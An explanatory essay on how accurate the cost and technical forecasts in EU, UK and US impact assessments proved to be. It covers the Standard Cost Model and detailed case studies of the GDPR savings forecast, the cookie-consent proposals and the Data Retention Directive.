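# How accurate were the technical predictions in impact assessments of technology laws?

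## What an impact assessment predicts and how to check it

An impact assessment is an official document that a government publishes with a proposed law or rule. It compares the government's options and forecasts their effects. Americans call it a regulatory impact analysis. In 1981 the United States became the first country to formally require them, when the Reagan administration demanded one for every major federal regulation (Harrington and Morgenstern, *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, 2004). The European Union and the United Kingdom later built their own systems.

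Much of an impact assessment can be checked later. For a technology law, officials typically forecast how many companies the law will cover, what each will pay, how the technology will develop, and whether the laboratories that must certify products will be ready in time. They make these forecasts before the rule applies (ex ante), and checking them requires measurements made once it is in force (ex post). The two are usually several years apart, and products in data protection, telecoms, biotechnology or AI can change a good deal in that time.

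### Who writes the forecasts and who checks them

In the EU, the European Commission department preparing a law drafts the assessment before the Commission adopts the proposal. The draft then goes to the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, whose nine full-time members are a director-general, who chairs it, four senior officials and four outside experts. According to the Commission's web page *What it does*, the Board can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations, or a negative opinion. After a negative opinion, the draft goes back to the department. After two, only a designated vice-president may submit the initiative to the commissioners. For example, the Board rejected the draft assessment for what became the Industrial Accelerator Act, then cleared the version it received in October 2025 on condition that the department revise it again.

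The Commission loosened this arrangement in April 2026 with *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). The Board still grades the assessments of major proposals, but for "targeted" ones, which leave a law's objectives largely unchanged, it only recommends improvements. In cases of extreme urgency, a commissioner may waive the normal procedure, and the department must then produce an analytical paper within three months of the proposal. The Commission expects these changes to let the Board review more proposals. Law professor Alberto Alemanno disagrees in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), because the Commission itself decides what counts as targeted or urgent and the Board has no power to question the urgency. Recent practice gives his concern some support. In its *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026), the environmental law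 charity ClientEarth quotes a count by the European Parliament's research service, which found that 62 of the 80 legislative proposals since December 2024 had come without an impact assessment, so there may never be a full forecast to check for those laws.

In the United States, forecasts accompany agency regulations rather than bills. Congress passes a statute, and a federal agency writes the detailed regulation under it and prepares the analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, reviews the analysis and can return it. Bills in Congress don't require such an analysis, so lawmakers may have settled important features of a rule before any analyst starts work. This was the system in 2016, when Wiener and Ribeiro noted in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro* that every president of the previous four decades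 had kept the requirement for agencies.

In Britain the responsible department writes the assessment, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent panel, examines the evidence before ministers make their final decision. The committee's *Evaluating Costs and Benefits for Regulatory Purposes* (2015) describes a second task, validating the department's estimate of direct costs to business. The UK Government's *Better Regulation Framework guidance* describes later reforms that aimed to make scrutiny earlier and extend it beyond those costs.

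All three bodies read these forecasts before the rule takes effect, so they can judge how well an estimate is argued but cannot yet check whether it is right.

### Five kinds of technical prediction

A technical prediction is a forecast or assumption about the technology, its uptake, the law's scope, the unit cost of complying, or the readiness of standards and testing bodies. Scope is the number of firms, products or systems the law covers, and unit cost is the cost of compliance for each one. Uptake is the number of people or firms that will use the technology or a procedure the law creates. Predictions about the direction of the technology concern which techniques will dominate and whether complying will get cheaper.

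Two American workplace rules show how differently technology can develop from what people expect. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set very strict limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical that causes liver cancer, the industry called them technically infeasible. Harrington and Morgenstern report that a substitute existed within a year of the final rule, at a tiny fraction of the predicted cost. OSHA then regulated coke oven fumes in much the same way, but the necessary inventions did not appear, and the government had to grant the industry relief.

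The remaining kind of prediction concerns the readiness of the organisations and standards that a law relies on. Much EU product law depends on a conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. Some makers may do this check themselves, but others must go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to do it. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, make the check easier because the law presumes that a product following them meets the matching requirements. An impact assessment that sets a date for a law to apply therefore includes an often unstated prediction that enough notified bodies and standards will exist by then.

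### Pricing a legal duty

Officials usually price paperwork with the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch invention according to a Canadian government manual on GCcollab. The version in the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) comes down to one multiplication:

Administrative cost = (hourly cost × hours per task) × (number of firms × times per year)

If a law also abolishes old duties, officials do the same multiplication for those duties and subtract the result. The Commission used this method to estimate the cost of the EU AI Act too.

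Suppose a law required makers of internet-connected door locks to file a security report once a year. There are 800 makers today, and officials expect 1,000 by the date the law would take effect, whether or not it passes. That forecast is part of the baseline, the expected situation without the law, so the cost estimate uses 1,000 makers. An engineer earns €40 an hour, and the toolbox adds 25% for overheads by default, making €50. If a report takes 40 hours, each firm spends €2,000 a year and all of them together spend €2 million.

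If insurers already ask lock makers for most of the same information, the firms would have spent some of that money without the law. Officials therefore estimate a business-as-usual factor, the share of the compliance cost that firms would have paid anyway, and subtract it. With a factor of 60%, the law itself causes a burden of €800,000. The toolbox gives a similar case, in which a firm must report its greenhouse gases under EU rules but would have had to report its carbon dioxide under national ones. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulatory Burden Measurement framework* (2024), an Australian government manual, uses the example of a rule that every airport must have a perimeter fence, which a normally efficient airport might well have built without the rule.

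The model covers only some of a law's effects. The toolbox does not count the cost of testing a product for a certificate as an administrative cost, so officials must estimate it separately. It also tells them to assume that every firm complies. British officials using the same model leave out "second order effects, such as behaviour change", according to the UK Government's *Technical annex*. The equation has no term for delays. The toolbox places unnecessary delays under "hassle costs", which it says most assessments do not analyse, so a shortage of notified bodies could keep a product off the market for a year without changing the total.

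### Scoring the forecast

Two years after the lock law takes effect, suppose a survey produces these figures:

| | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Hours per report | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Hourly cost | €50 | €50 | 1.0 |
| Share of cost due to the law | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Yearly burden | €0.8 million | €3.6 million | 4.5 |

The score is the ratio of forecast to outcome, here 0.8 divided by 3.6, or 0.22. A perfect forecast scores 1, but nobody expects that, so researchers allow a tolerance band. Wiener and Ribeiro describe a band of 25% either way (0.75 to 1.25 on this scale), which they call a loose definition of accuracy. A ratio below the band marks an underestimate and one above it an overestimate. The lock forecast was too low by a factor of 4.5 because the errors in its inputs multiplied, although no single input was off by more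 than a factor of two.

Errors in scope and unit cost can also cancel. If 500 firms had spent 80 hours each, the cost before the subtraction would have matched the €2 million forecast, even though one input would have been half its forecast value and the other double. It is therefore better to score scope and unit cost separately where the figures allow. Harrington and Morgenstern found that, in the cases they collected, regulators had overestimated total costs mainly because they never fully put the rules into force, while their unit cost estimates showed no overall bias.

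Whether a forecast was too high or too low can help identify why it was wrong. Wiener and Ribeiro list three common causes of error: industry supplies inflated cost figures, analysts assume that technology will not change, and analysts misjudge how many firms will comply. The first two raise cost forecasts, while the third can raise or lower them.

A prediction is easier to check when it gives a number. If officials expect ten notified bodies by the date a law starts to apply, one can count the bodies on that day. If they assume only that there will be "sufficient capacity", one can only record whether firms found someone to test their products, and how late.

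### Why so few forecasts get a score

The law that comes into force is often not the law that officials assessed. In the EU, Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend the Commission's proposal. According to the Commission in 2026, neither now assesses the effects of its amendments, though Parliament sometimes did in the past. The Council never did. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, were added after the impact assessment. National governments may then add further requirements, and under the toolbox, officials should not guess at these. If Parliament had exempted small lock makers, the forecast of 1,000 firms would have been about a different law, and it would be unfair to count it as wrong. It would still be fair to check the forecast of 40 hours per report, as long as the report itself stayed the same.

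What would have happened without the law is harder to check, because nobody can observe it. An inspector can count firms and time their paperwork, but the business-as-usual factor estimates what those firms would have done without the law. Their own answers are only partly reliable, since a company that dislikes the law has a reason to say it would have done nothing. Harrington and Morgenstern give the example of electronic fuel injection, which spread throughout the American car industry in the 1980s under pollution rules, fuel-economy rules and ordinary competition. In 2004 analysts were still arguing over how much of its cost to attribute to the Clean Air Act of 1970. The 80% in the outcome column of the lock example is therefore also an estimate, and it accounts for more of the prediction error than either of the two quantities that could be measured.

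Often a forecast can't be checked because no one gathered the data. Harrington, Morgenstern and a colleague asked experts around the world for studies that compared forecast and actual results on both cost and effectiveness, and ended up with a handful. Companies treat their spending as confidential. The US Census Bureau surveyed firms on what they spent to control pollution, but their answers could not be tied to a particular regulation. The European Commission does evaluate its laws after the fact, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that the quality of these evaluations hit an all-time low in 2024, according to *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) by Regelrådet, the Swedish regulatory watchdog. Many relied on the opinions of small, self-selected groups of stakeholders. Only some forecasts are therefore ever checked, and Wiener and Ribeiro warn that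 these may not represent the rest.

### Whether a wrong total does any harm

Defenders of impact assessment reasonably reply that it is meant to help officials choose between options, and that an inaccurate total can still lead to a good choice. The Commission's toolbox tends to support this view. Its cost figures are "meant to convey magnitudes", and where the benefits are fixed, officials need to know only the relative costs of the options.

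A wrong forecast can still rank the options correctly if the error affects all of them equally, but an error in one option's unit cost can reverse the ranking. Suppose the lock law's alternative to the yearly report was a yearly laboratory test at €1,200 per firm, which no maker would have bought without the law. On the forecast, the report costs €0.8 million and the test €1.2 million, so officials choose the report. If they got only the number of firms wrong, the true figures are €1.2 million and €1.8 million, and the report is still cheaper. But the other two errors, on hours and on business as usual, affect only the report. With those included, it costs €3.6 million, twice as much as the test, and officials chose the wrong option.

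The defence also assumes that somebody ranked the options. Harrington and Morgenstern cite a review of 48 American analyses from 1996 to 1999, only a quarter of which worked out the costs and benefits of any alternative. They note that agencies often began the analysis after choosing the option they preferred. But they also cite twelve case studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency in which every author believed the analysis had lowered the cost of the final rule, though most of those authors had been close to the rule they were describing.

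Totals are also useful. A government that expects 1,000 firms will hire inspectors for 1,000. Under its "one in, one out" policy, the Commission must also express each proposal's administrative burden as a single sum in euros and offset it with cuts elsewhere in the same policy area. If it forecast €0.8 million for the lock law, it would have to find only €0.8 million in savings, even though lock makers would be paying €3.6 million.

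## The GDPR: forecast savings and measured costs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It sets rules for how companies and public bodies collect, store and use information about people, and has applied since 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive, which each member state had turned into its own national law. By 2012 there were 27 of these laws, and a company with branches in several countries had to follow each country's law.

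When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, it forecast in its *Impact Assessment* (2012) that firms would save about €2.3 billion a year. The law would give individuals more rights and firms more duties, but officials expected the cost of those duties to be smaller than the savings from a single set of rules, which would end a lot of duplicate paperwork. One of the annexes gives enough of the inputs to recalculate the figure.

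### How officials reached €2.3 billion

Officials first had to estimate the number of data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, because no statistics existed. In a panel of 383 small and medium-sized firms, 36% had a privacy page on their website and 48% had at some time given people the information that the law required. Officials applied the midpoint, 42%, to the EU's 21 million firms and arrived at 8,821,638 controllers. Almost any firm with staff or customers holds personal data, so this was a count of firms that were obeying the old law. The model left out the new costs for any of the other 12 million firms that a stricter law might push into complying.

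Officials estimated how many firms were affected by differences between national laws, which they called "legal fragmentation". They used a survey in which 21% of retailers said they sold to consumers in other EU countries, and assumed the same share for every kind of business. They then assumed that half of those firms also had an establishment abroad (a branch or just a single agent), which made them subject to a second national law. This gave an estimate of 926,272 firms.

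Officials estimated that each extra country cost a firm €5,000: ten hours of a lawyer's time at €250 an hour, €2,000 for translation and ten hours of office work at €50 an hour. They expected firms to repeat this every five years as technology changed, so the cost was €1,000 a year per country. This gives their total of €2.911 billion a year if 88,217 firms paid for one extra country, 264,649 for two and 573,407 for four.

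The last of those numbers is hard to believe. The Commission counted only about 250,000 firms with 50 or more employees in the EU. For the number to be right, more than twice that many firms would have needed a presence in at least four other countries. The survey covered companies with more than ten employees, but officials also applied its result to smaller ones, which make up more than 90% of EU firms.

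The regulation would also abolish firms' duty to notify the national data protection authority of their data processing. Officials gave the example of a chain of shops in 15 countries that would spend €12,475 on lawyers and fees to meet this duty. National authorities had reported 552,840 new notifications in 2009. Officials raised this to 650,000 to allow for five countries without figures. At €200 per notification, they calculated a saving of €130 million a year. A summary table in the same document gives €80 million for the same saving.

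Officials weighed the cost of new paperwork against these savings. Firms would have to give people clearer information, which officials estimated would take each of the 8.8 million controllers two hours of office work, once. Firms would also have to show that they complied, which would take four hours every three years. Finally, they would have to report data breaches, and officials expected 1,000 extra reports a year at €20,000 each.

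| Yearly effect on firms' costs | € million |
|---|---|
| End of legal fragmentation | −2,911 |
| End of notifications | −130 |
| Clearer information (€882 million once, spread over five years) | +176 |
| Proof of compliance | +582 |
| Breach reports | +20 |
| Net | −2,263 |

This is the €2.3 billion saving in the main text. The annex instead counts the whole €882 million cost in a single year, which gives a saving of €1.56 billion.

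Neither total includes the two most expensive new duties, because the annex covered only the cost of supplying information. One was to appoint a data protection officer, who supervises how an organisation handles personal data. The Commission counted 40,000 large firms and estimated that a full-time officer would cost €80,000 a year. If none of those firms had an officer yet, the cost would be €3.2 billion, more than the entire saving. Officials assumed that 90% already had someone doing the job, which reduced the cost to €320 million. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) gives this cost but does not subtract it from the saving.

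The other requirement was a written assessment of the privacy risks of a new product or project. Officials put the cost of each assessment at €14,000, €34,500 or €149,000, depending on its size, but never estimated how many firms would carry one out. About 140,000 of the smallest assessments a year, or one for every 63 controllers, would have used up the saving that remained after paying for the data protection officers.

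Officials also treated business as usual inconsistently. For paperwork, they set the business-as-usual factor at zero, which assumes that no firm would have written a privacy notice without a law. For data protection officers, they assumed that 90% of large firms already had the staff. Both assumptions made the net saving look larger.

### Objections before the law passed

The Commission's Impact Assessment Board, the forerunner of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, discussed a draft in September 2011. In the European Commission's *Opinion* (2011), the Board asked officials to explain the figures for total burden and fragmentation better and make them more robust. Officials replied that they had entirely revised the calculations, but some errors remained. For one existing duty, the assessment's text allows four hours of legal work, which would put the burden of the old directive at €6.1 billion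 a year. The calculation gives the published total of €5.3 billion only if the work takes two hours. This doesn't change the forecast saving, but it suggests that nobody checked the total against the text.

The UK government published its own assessment in November 2012, which put the net cost to the UK at £100 million to £360 million a year. The Ministry of Justice's *Government response to Justice Select Committee's opinion* (2013) called the €2.3 billion a "significant over-estimate". The ministry expected a benefit of £150 million and a cost of £370 million in 2016–17, according to Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ*.

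The ministry complained that the Commission had not counted all the costs. *UK Government Challenges Expected Benefits of Draft European Data Protection Regulation*, by the lawyer Macmillan, lists the costs the ministry named: data protection officers, risk assessments, breach reports and proof of compliance. The Commission had counted breach reports and proof of compliance, and estimated that proof of compliance would cost more than half a billion euros a year. It had left officers and risk assessments out of its net figure.

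The Commission and the Ministry of Justice differed most over how many smaller firms would need a data protection officer. The Commission expected 9,800 in the whole EU, because it assumed, without data, that one small or medium-sized controller in a thousand did risky processing. (The text of its impact assessment has 0.001%, but the table uses 0.001, which is a hundred times more.) The ministry expected around 42,000 in the UK alone, at a cost of £30 million to £180 million a year. That is roughly £700 to £4,300 per firm, not wildly different from the Commission's €1,000. The ministry wasn't neutral, since it wanted a directive instead of a regulation and opposed compulsory officers altogether.

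The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wanted better evidence and hired the consultancy London Economics (2013) to survey data protection professionals. The results, which the regulator published in May 2013, cast doubt on both governments' figures. According to the regulator's *Report highlights uncertainty on cost of EU data protection reform*, 87% of the 506 businesses could not estimate what the reform would cost them, and 82% could not say what they were already spending. Four in ten did not fully understand any of the reform's ten main provisions. A few large organisations skewed the average cost because they were better able to give a figure.

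One result made the Commission's 90% assumption look reasonable, at least for the UK. The vast majority of companies with more than 250 employees already had someone working on data protection.

### National differences after 2018

Almost all of the forecast saving depended on national differences disappearing. Officials subtracted the full €2.9 billion cost of fragmentation, which assumed that the regulation would remove all of it. If the cost of data protection officers is counted but the cost of risk assessments is not, the regulation had to remove about a third of fragmentation costs for firms to break even.

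Parliament and the Council then restored some of the differences between national rules. For example, the Commission had assessed a single rule that online services would need a parent's permission to use the data of a child under 13. The final law sets the age limit at 16 but lets each country set it as low as 13, so a company that offers an app to teenagers must again check each country's rule. In its first report on the GDPR, in June 2020, the Commission said such national options were one reason the rules remained fragmented.

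The new system of supervision also worked less smoothly than officials had hoped. Under the "one-stop shop", a company active in several countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main establishment. Officials expected this to reduce firms' costs but did not estimate the saving separately. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the most important cases. Other countries' authorities have often disagreed with its draft decisions.

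In its 2020 report, the Commission called for more efficient and uniform handling of cross-border cases. It also found that authorities' resources were still uneven, although their combined staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019. In its second report, in July 2024, the Commission found that authorities still interpreted basic concepts differently. For example, they disagreed about the legal ground on which researchers may use patients' data in clinical trials. In 2025 the EU adopted another regulation to align the procedures for cross-border cases.

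Both reports are evidence that fragmentation continued. Neither gives a figure for how much of the €2.9 billion firms still pay.

### Effects on data, apps and advertising

In 2012 officials expected that stronger data protection would raise consumers' trust and therefore online trade, though they gave no number. Economists have since measured several effects on firms, mostly by comparing European firms or users with those elsewhere, or the period before May 2018 with the period after.

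*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the EU firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms. The paper estimates that data costs would have had to rise by an average of 20% to cause cuts of this size. That figure reflects anything about the law that discourages firms from holding data, including the risk of a fine. The effect on firms' total production costs varied widely between industries, depending on how much each relies on data.

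Another NBER paper, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and half as many new apps entered in the following quarters. In the economists' model, consumers would in the long run lose about a third of the value they got from apps. The model leaves out the value of privacy, though, and some of the apps that left may have depended on data practices that the law was meant to stop.

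In online advertising, part of the measured loss came from users whom firms could no longer track. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found that recorded page views and online sales from EU users fell by about 12% across 1,084 firms, but some of those users were still visiting and buying after refusing tracking. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found a similar drop of 12.5% in the number of consumers visible to a data company that served travel websites. The company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, which made them more valuable to advertisers and offset part of the loss.

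### Which forecasts can be scored

None of these studies is comparable with the €2.3 billion forecast, because the forecast covered paperwork costs, while the studies measure the quantity of data, the number of apps or the revenue of websites. The cost of data could rise by 20% while paperwork costs fell, and that rise could be far larger than any saving on paperwork.

Checking the forecast saving properly would require the yearly paperwork costs of the same firms under the old laws and under the new one, but nobody measured the costs under the old laws. The €5.3 billion estimate came from a model, and most British firms could not have said what they spent. The Commission planned periodic surveys of the time and money that controllers spent dealing with the laws of other member states, but its 2020 and 2024 reports contain no such figures. The law also changed before it was adopted, and nobody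 recalculated the saving for the final text.

People have judged the forecast even though no one has scored it. *Who regulates the regulators* (2020), from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, says that costs to business were much greater than the Commission expected. This may well be true of total spending, which must have included spending by many firms to catch up with duties they had ignored since 1995, but the Commission never forecast total spending.

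The GDPR ended the duty to notify authorities, as forecast. In its place, controllers must keep their own register of what they do with personal data. Officials in 2012 treated this as routine administration with no extra cost, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's proposal in May 2025 to cut costs for most firms with fewer than 750 employees by exempting them from keeping the register.

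The least accurate forecast was the number of breach reports. Officials expected 4,000 a year. They thought the telecoms sector was already reporting 3,000 and that extending the duty to every sector would add 1,000. They had extrapolated from 319 breaches reported to the UK regulator in 2008–09. The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys the authorities every year, counted about 121,000 reports in the year to January 2021. Its survey also covers the UK, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but including them cannot explain a gap of that size. The score is 4,000 divided by 121,000, or 0.03.

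The final law was, if anything, less strict than the version officials had assessed. It gives firms 72 hours to report a breach instead of 24 and exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission's own evidence also suggested that breaches could be numerous. In the panel of 383 smaller firms, 27 said they had at some time lost personal data or had it stolen or misused. The panel was not representative, but the same share of 8.8 million controllers would be more than 600,000 firms.

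The forecast price of €20,000 was for a serious incident, but a report may concern a single email sent to the wrong address. Multiplying that price by the 121,000 reports would therefore give a misleading total of €2.4 billion a year, more than the whole forecast saving. Of the 12 panel firms that could say what it had cost them to inform the people affected, half gave less than €500. The forecast was therefore much too low for the number of reports and probably too high for the cost of each, and nobody has measured the total cost.

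One of the few estimates of the GDPR's benefits also concerns the breach duty. In 2025 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, estimated that the duty had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft across the EU. People who learn that their data has been stolen can block a card or change a password, and firms have a reason to improve their security. The CNIL enforces the law, and its figure comes from a model because prevented thefts can't be counted. Officials in 2012 had entered the duty only as a cost, and their net figure included no euro value for any of the protection that the law was meant to provide.

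The forecast for data protection officers can't be judged fairly. Officials expected about 50,000 private firms to need one. In 2019 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer. But lawmakers had dropped the 250-employee threshold and tied the duty to large-scale monitoring or sensitive data. The registrations also include public authorities, for which officials had made no estimate, and many German firms that appointed officers under stricter national rules. Several organisations can also share one outside officer, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of the cost.

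### Consent in the browser

Officials separately forecast savings from changing the rules on cookies, the small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often for advertising. The ePrivacy Directive, an older law that applies alongside the GDPR, requires websites to ask permission for most cookies. In January 2017 the Commission proposed replacing it with an ePrivacy Regulation, under which browsers would ask people for their general privacy choice and many websites could drop their consent banners. The impact assessment forecast that this would save firms about €950 million a year.

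This forecast depended on websites accepting the browser's answer. The proposal still let them ask visitors individually, and sites funded by targeted advertising would have had a strong reason to do so after the browser refused. The €950 million forecast cannot be checked because the rule never took effect. The Council removed the browser article from its negotiating position in 2021, and the Council and Parliament could not agree on the rest of the law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

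The idea returned nine months later in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. The Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It published a staff analysis with the package but no full impact assessment. Under the proposal, browsers would send each website a machine-readable signal of the user's choice. Most sites would have to respect it, though media companies would be exempt. A site that received a refusal could not ask again for six months. The proposal went further than the 2017 version, which had left sites free to ask.

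In the same package, the Commission proposed that firms report a breach to the authority only if it is likely to put people at high risk. This would reduce the number of reports, which the Commission had badly underestimated. It also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data and stating explicitly that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest", without asking for consent, when they use personal data to develop AI.

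In June 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported that the Council intended to delete the browser duty after intense lobbying. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) confirms that the position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 contains no obligation for browsers. Websites would instead have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). They would need no consent for cookies that measure ads chosen to match the page or that limit how often a visitor sees the same ad. The Council accepted the rule on AI but kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

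None of this is law yet, though the package's changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, which it must do before negotiating with the Council. Unless Parliament insists on the browser duty, firms will keep their banners and the 2017 forecast will stay untested.

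## The EU Data Retention Directive: the cost and use of stored phone records

The ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, also requires phone and internet companies to erase or anonymise records of customers' communications once they no longer need them for transmission or billing. Police had long used those records, but by the early 2000s companies were keeping fewer of them because customers with flat rates or prepaid cards didn't need to be billed for each call. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU passed the Data Retention Directive, which made companies store the records for the police.

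The directive, adopted in March 2006, covered fixed and mobile phones, internet access, email and internet telephony. Companies had to keep data showing who contacted whom, when, for how long, by what kind of service and with what equipment, as well as the location of mobile phones. They also had to keep any records they made of unanswered calls. The directive did not require them to keep the content of calls and messages. Each member state chose a storage period between six months and two years and decided which offences counted as the "serious crime" that justified storage.

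### The cost estimates of 2005

In a draft of its 2005 impact assessment, the European Commission analysed the effects of only one option, because officials had already rejected the others. The main alternative was data preservation, or "quick freeze", in which police order a company to keep a particular person's records from that day on. Officials objected that investigators could not use it to get earlier records. The Madrid investigators had relied on phone records up to six months old.

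Officials did not produce a cost estimate of their own. They collected these:

| Who supplied the estimate | What it covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ETNO, the telecoms operators' association | One year's storage by a large operator | Over €150 million, including at least €50 million a year in overheads |
| Large firms, quoted by Alvaro, a member of the European Parliament | Phone records, per firm | About €180 million a year, plus up to €50 million a year to run |
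| A large internet and email provider | One year's storage of internet records | €61 million over four years |
| The consultancy KPMG, for the Dutch justice ministry | Phone records | Hundreds of thousands of euros |
| KPMG | A broad set of internet records, for a large provider | €1.5–2 million, possibly double as use grew |
| A large mobile operator | Keeping call records for a year instead of four days | About €1 million |
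| A member state with a retention law | Phone records kept for three years | About €5 million |

The highest estimate for phone records was hundreds of times KPMG's. Part of the gap arose because industry had mostly priced an earlier draft law by four member states, which had longer storage periods and an open-ended list of data. The internet provider said its cost would rise from €61 million to €163 million if it also had to keep email headers. KPMG also had difficulty with scope because the earlier draft was vague about which internet data companies would have to store, according to *Data retention will cost providers millions* (2005) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

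Officials thought the true cost would be far below industry's estimates, but they never chose a figure per operator or calculated an EU total. They also gave no separate figure for the cost of retrieving records for police.

Officials also did not forecast how many records companies would have to store. They gave only growth rates, including a German industry estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 14 months, which would mean about 35-fold growth in six years. If costs had risen as fast as traffic, KPMG's allowance for a doubling would have lasted only 14 months. Officials expected storage and retrieval technology to get cheaper, but did not estimate by how much. In November 2005 a Dutch Senate committee complained that the minister was still relying on KPMG's 2004 calculations although traffic had kept growing, according to a letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal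 (2005).

The Commission proposed storing phone records for one year and internet records for six months, with governments repaying companies' extra costs. Lawmakers replaced the fixed periods with a range and left out the repayments. When the European Parliament approved the law in December 2005, it asked for a further study of the effects on the internal market and consumers. The Commission declined, according to EDRi's *Commission refuses to do an impact assessment on the data retention*.

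### How old the records would need to be

To forecast how useful the directive would be, officials looked at the age of the records police requested. A 2004 study of seven countries by WIK, a research company, found that 80–85% of requests were for data no more than three months old and 95% were for data no more than six months old. Police replied that they did not ask for records they knew no longer existed. Research by one member state in May 2005 found that about 13% of requests were for data between six and twelve months old, mostly in cases such as murder and terrorism. A British expert said that 85% of serious and organised crime cases needed data between six and 24 months old.

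From this evidence officials concluded that keeping phone records for a year and internet records for six months would let companies answer almost all requests. They also cited an Erasmus University Rotterdam study of 65 investigations, which suggested that keeping records for a year would help in the most serious cases. EDRi's *Dutch study fails to prove usefulness and necessity data retention* (2005) disputes that conclusion. The Dutch justice ministry had chosen the 65 cases as good examples, and in virtually all of them police got the phone records they needed when companies kept them for three months on average.

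Nobody estimated how many more crimes the police would solve. The draft has anecdotes instead, such as a murder that police solved by tracing the victim's internet chats.

### What companies and governments paid

The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) gives no measured total cost. Eight operators sent estimates, which varied widely, and most of those that replied could not quantify the effect on their prices or investment. Industry associations called the burden "enormous" for smaller providers.

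The best figures come from governments that repaid companies. Dividing them by the number of requests gives a rough price for each one:

| | Repaid to companies | Requests in a year | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | €55 million over three years | 470,222 (2008) | €39 |
| Belgium | €22 million (2008) | About 300,000, phone only | €73 |
| Czech Republic | €6.8 million (2009) | 280,271 (2009) | €24 |
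| Finland | €1 million | 4,070 (2009) | €246 |

The British government covered both investment and running costs, and paid the whole industry about €18 million a year. ETNO had forecast more than €150 million for a single large operator. Repayments may understate costs, since a government can refuse part of a bill, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The industry forecasts were probably much too high, at least for Britain. In 2005, governments with experience of retention had all estimated the cost at less than €10 million. These estimates were closer, though Britain and Belgium spent about twice that amount.

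The evaluation also quotes a 2008 study by Gansterer and Ilger, which estimated costs for an internet provider with half a million customers. Storage would cost about €375,000 in the first year and €9,870 a month after that. A retrieval system would cost about €131,000 to set up and €28,960 a month to run. Answering police requests would therefore cost about three times as much each month as storing the data. In 2005, officials had given no estimate for the cost of answering requests.

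### Two million requests

In 2008 and 2009, 19 states together reported over two million requests a year. Cyprus reported 34 in 2008, Germany 12,684 and France 503,437. Poland reported more than a million in 2009, over half of that year's total, but Polish police had to send the same request to each of the main mobile operators, so the number of separate inquiries was much lower. The Commission found no obvious explanation for the differences between states. Cecilia Malmström, the responsible commissioner, argued that police would not spend money on so many requests if the data were not helpful. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected in *European Commission top 10 misleading statements on data retention* (2011) that police outside Poland asked for far less data. The 2005 draft did not forecast the number of requests, so there is no prediction to compare with these figures.

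The forecast about the age of records can be scored. Nine states broke down their 2008 requests:

| Age of the records | Fixed phone | Mobile phone | Internet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3–6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6–12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over a year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The Commission's proposed one-year retention period for phone records would have covered at least 97% of requests, as forecast, but its proposed six months for internet records would have covered only 75%. In 2005, one member state put the share of requests for data six to twelve months old at 13%, very close to the actual 12%. WIK's study put the share for data older than six months at 5%, but the actual share was 14%.

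British requests made up well over half of this sample, so the averages mostly describe Britain. The police were also right that their requests depend on which records exist. In Poland, where companies had to keep all the records for two years, nearly 10% of requests in 2009 were for records more than a year old. The British expert's claim about serious crime cannot be checked, because the statistics do not show what each request was for.

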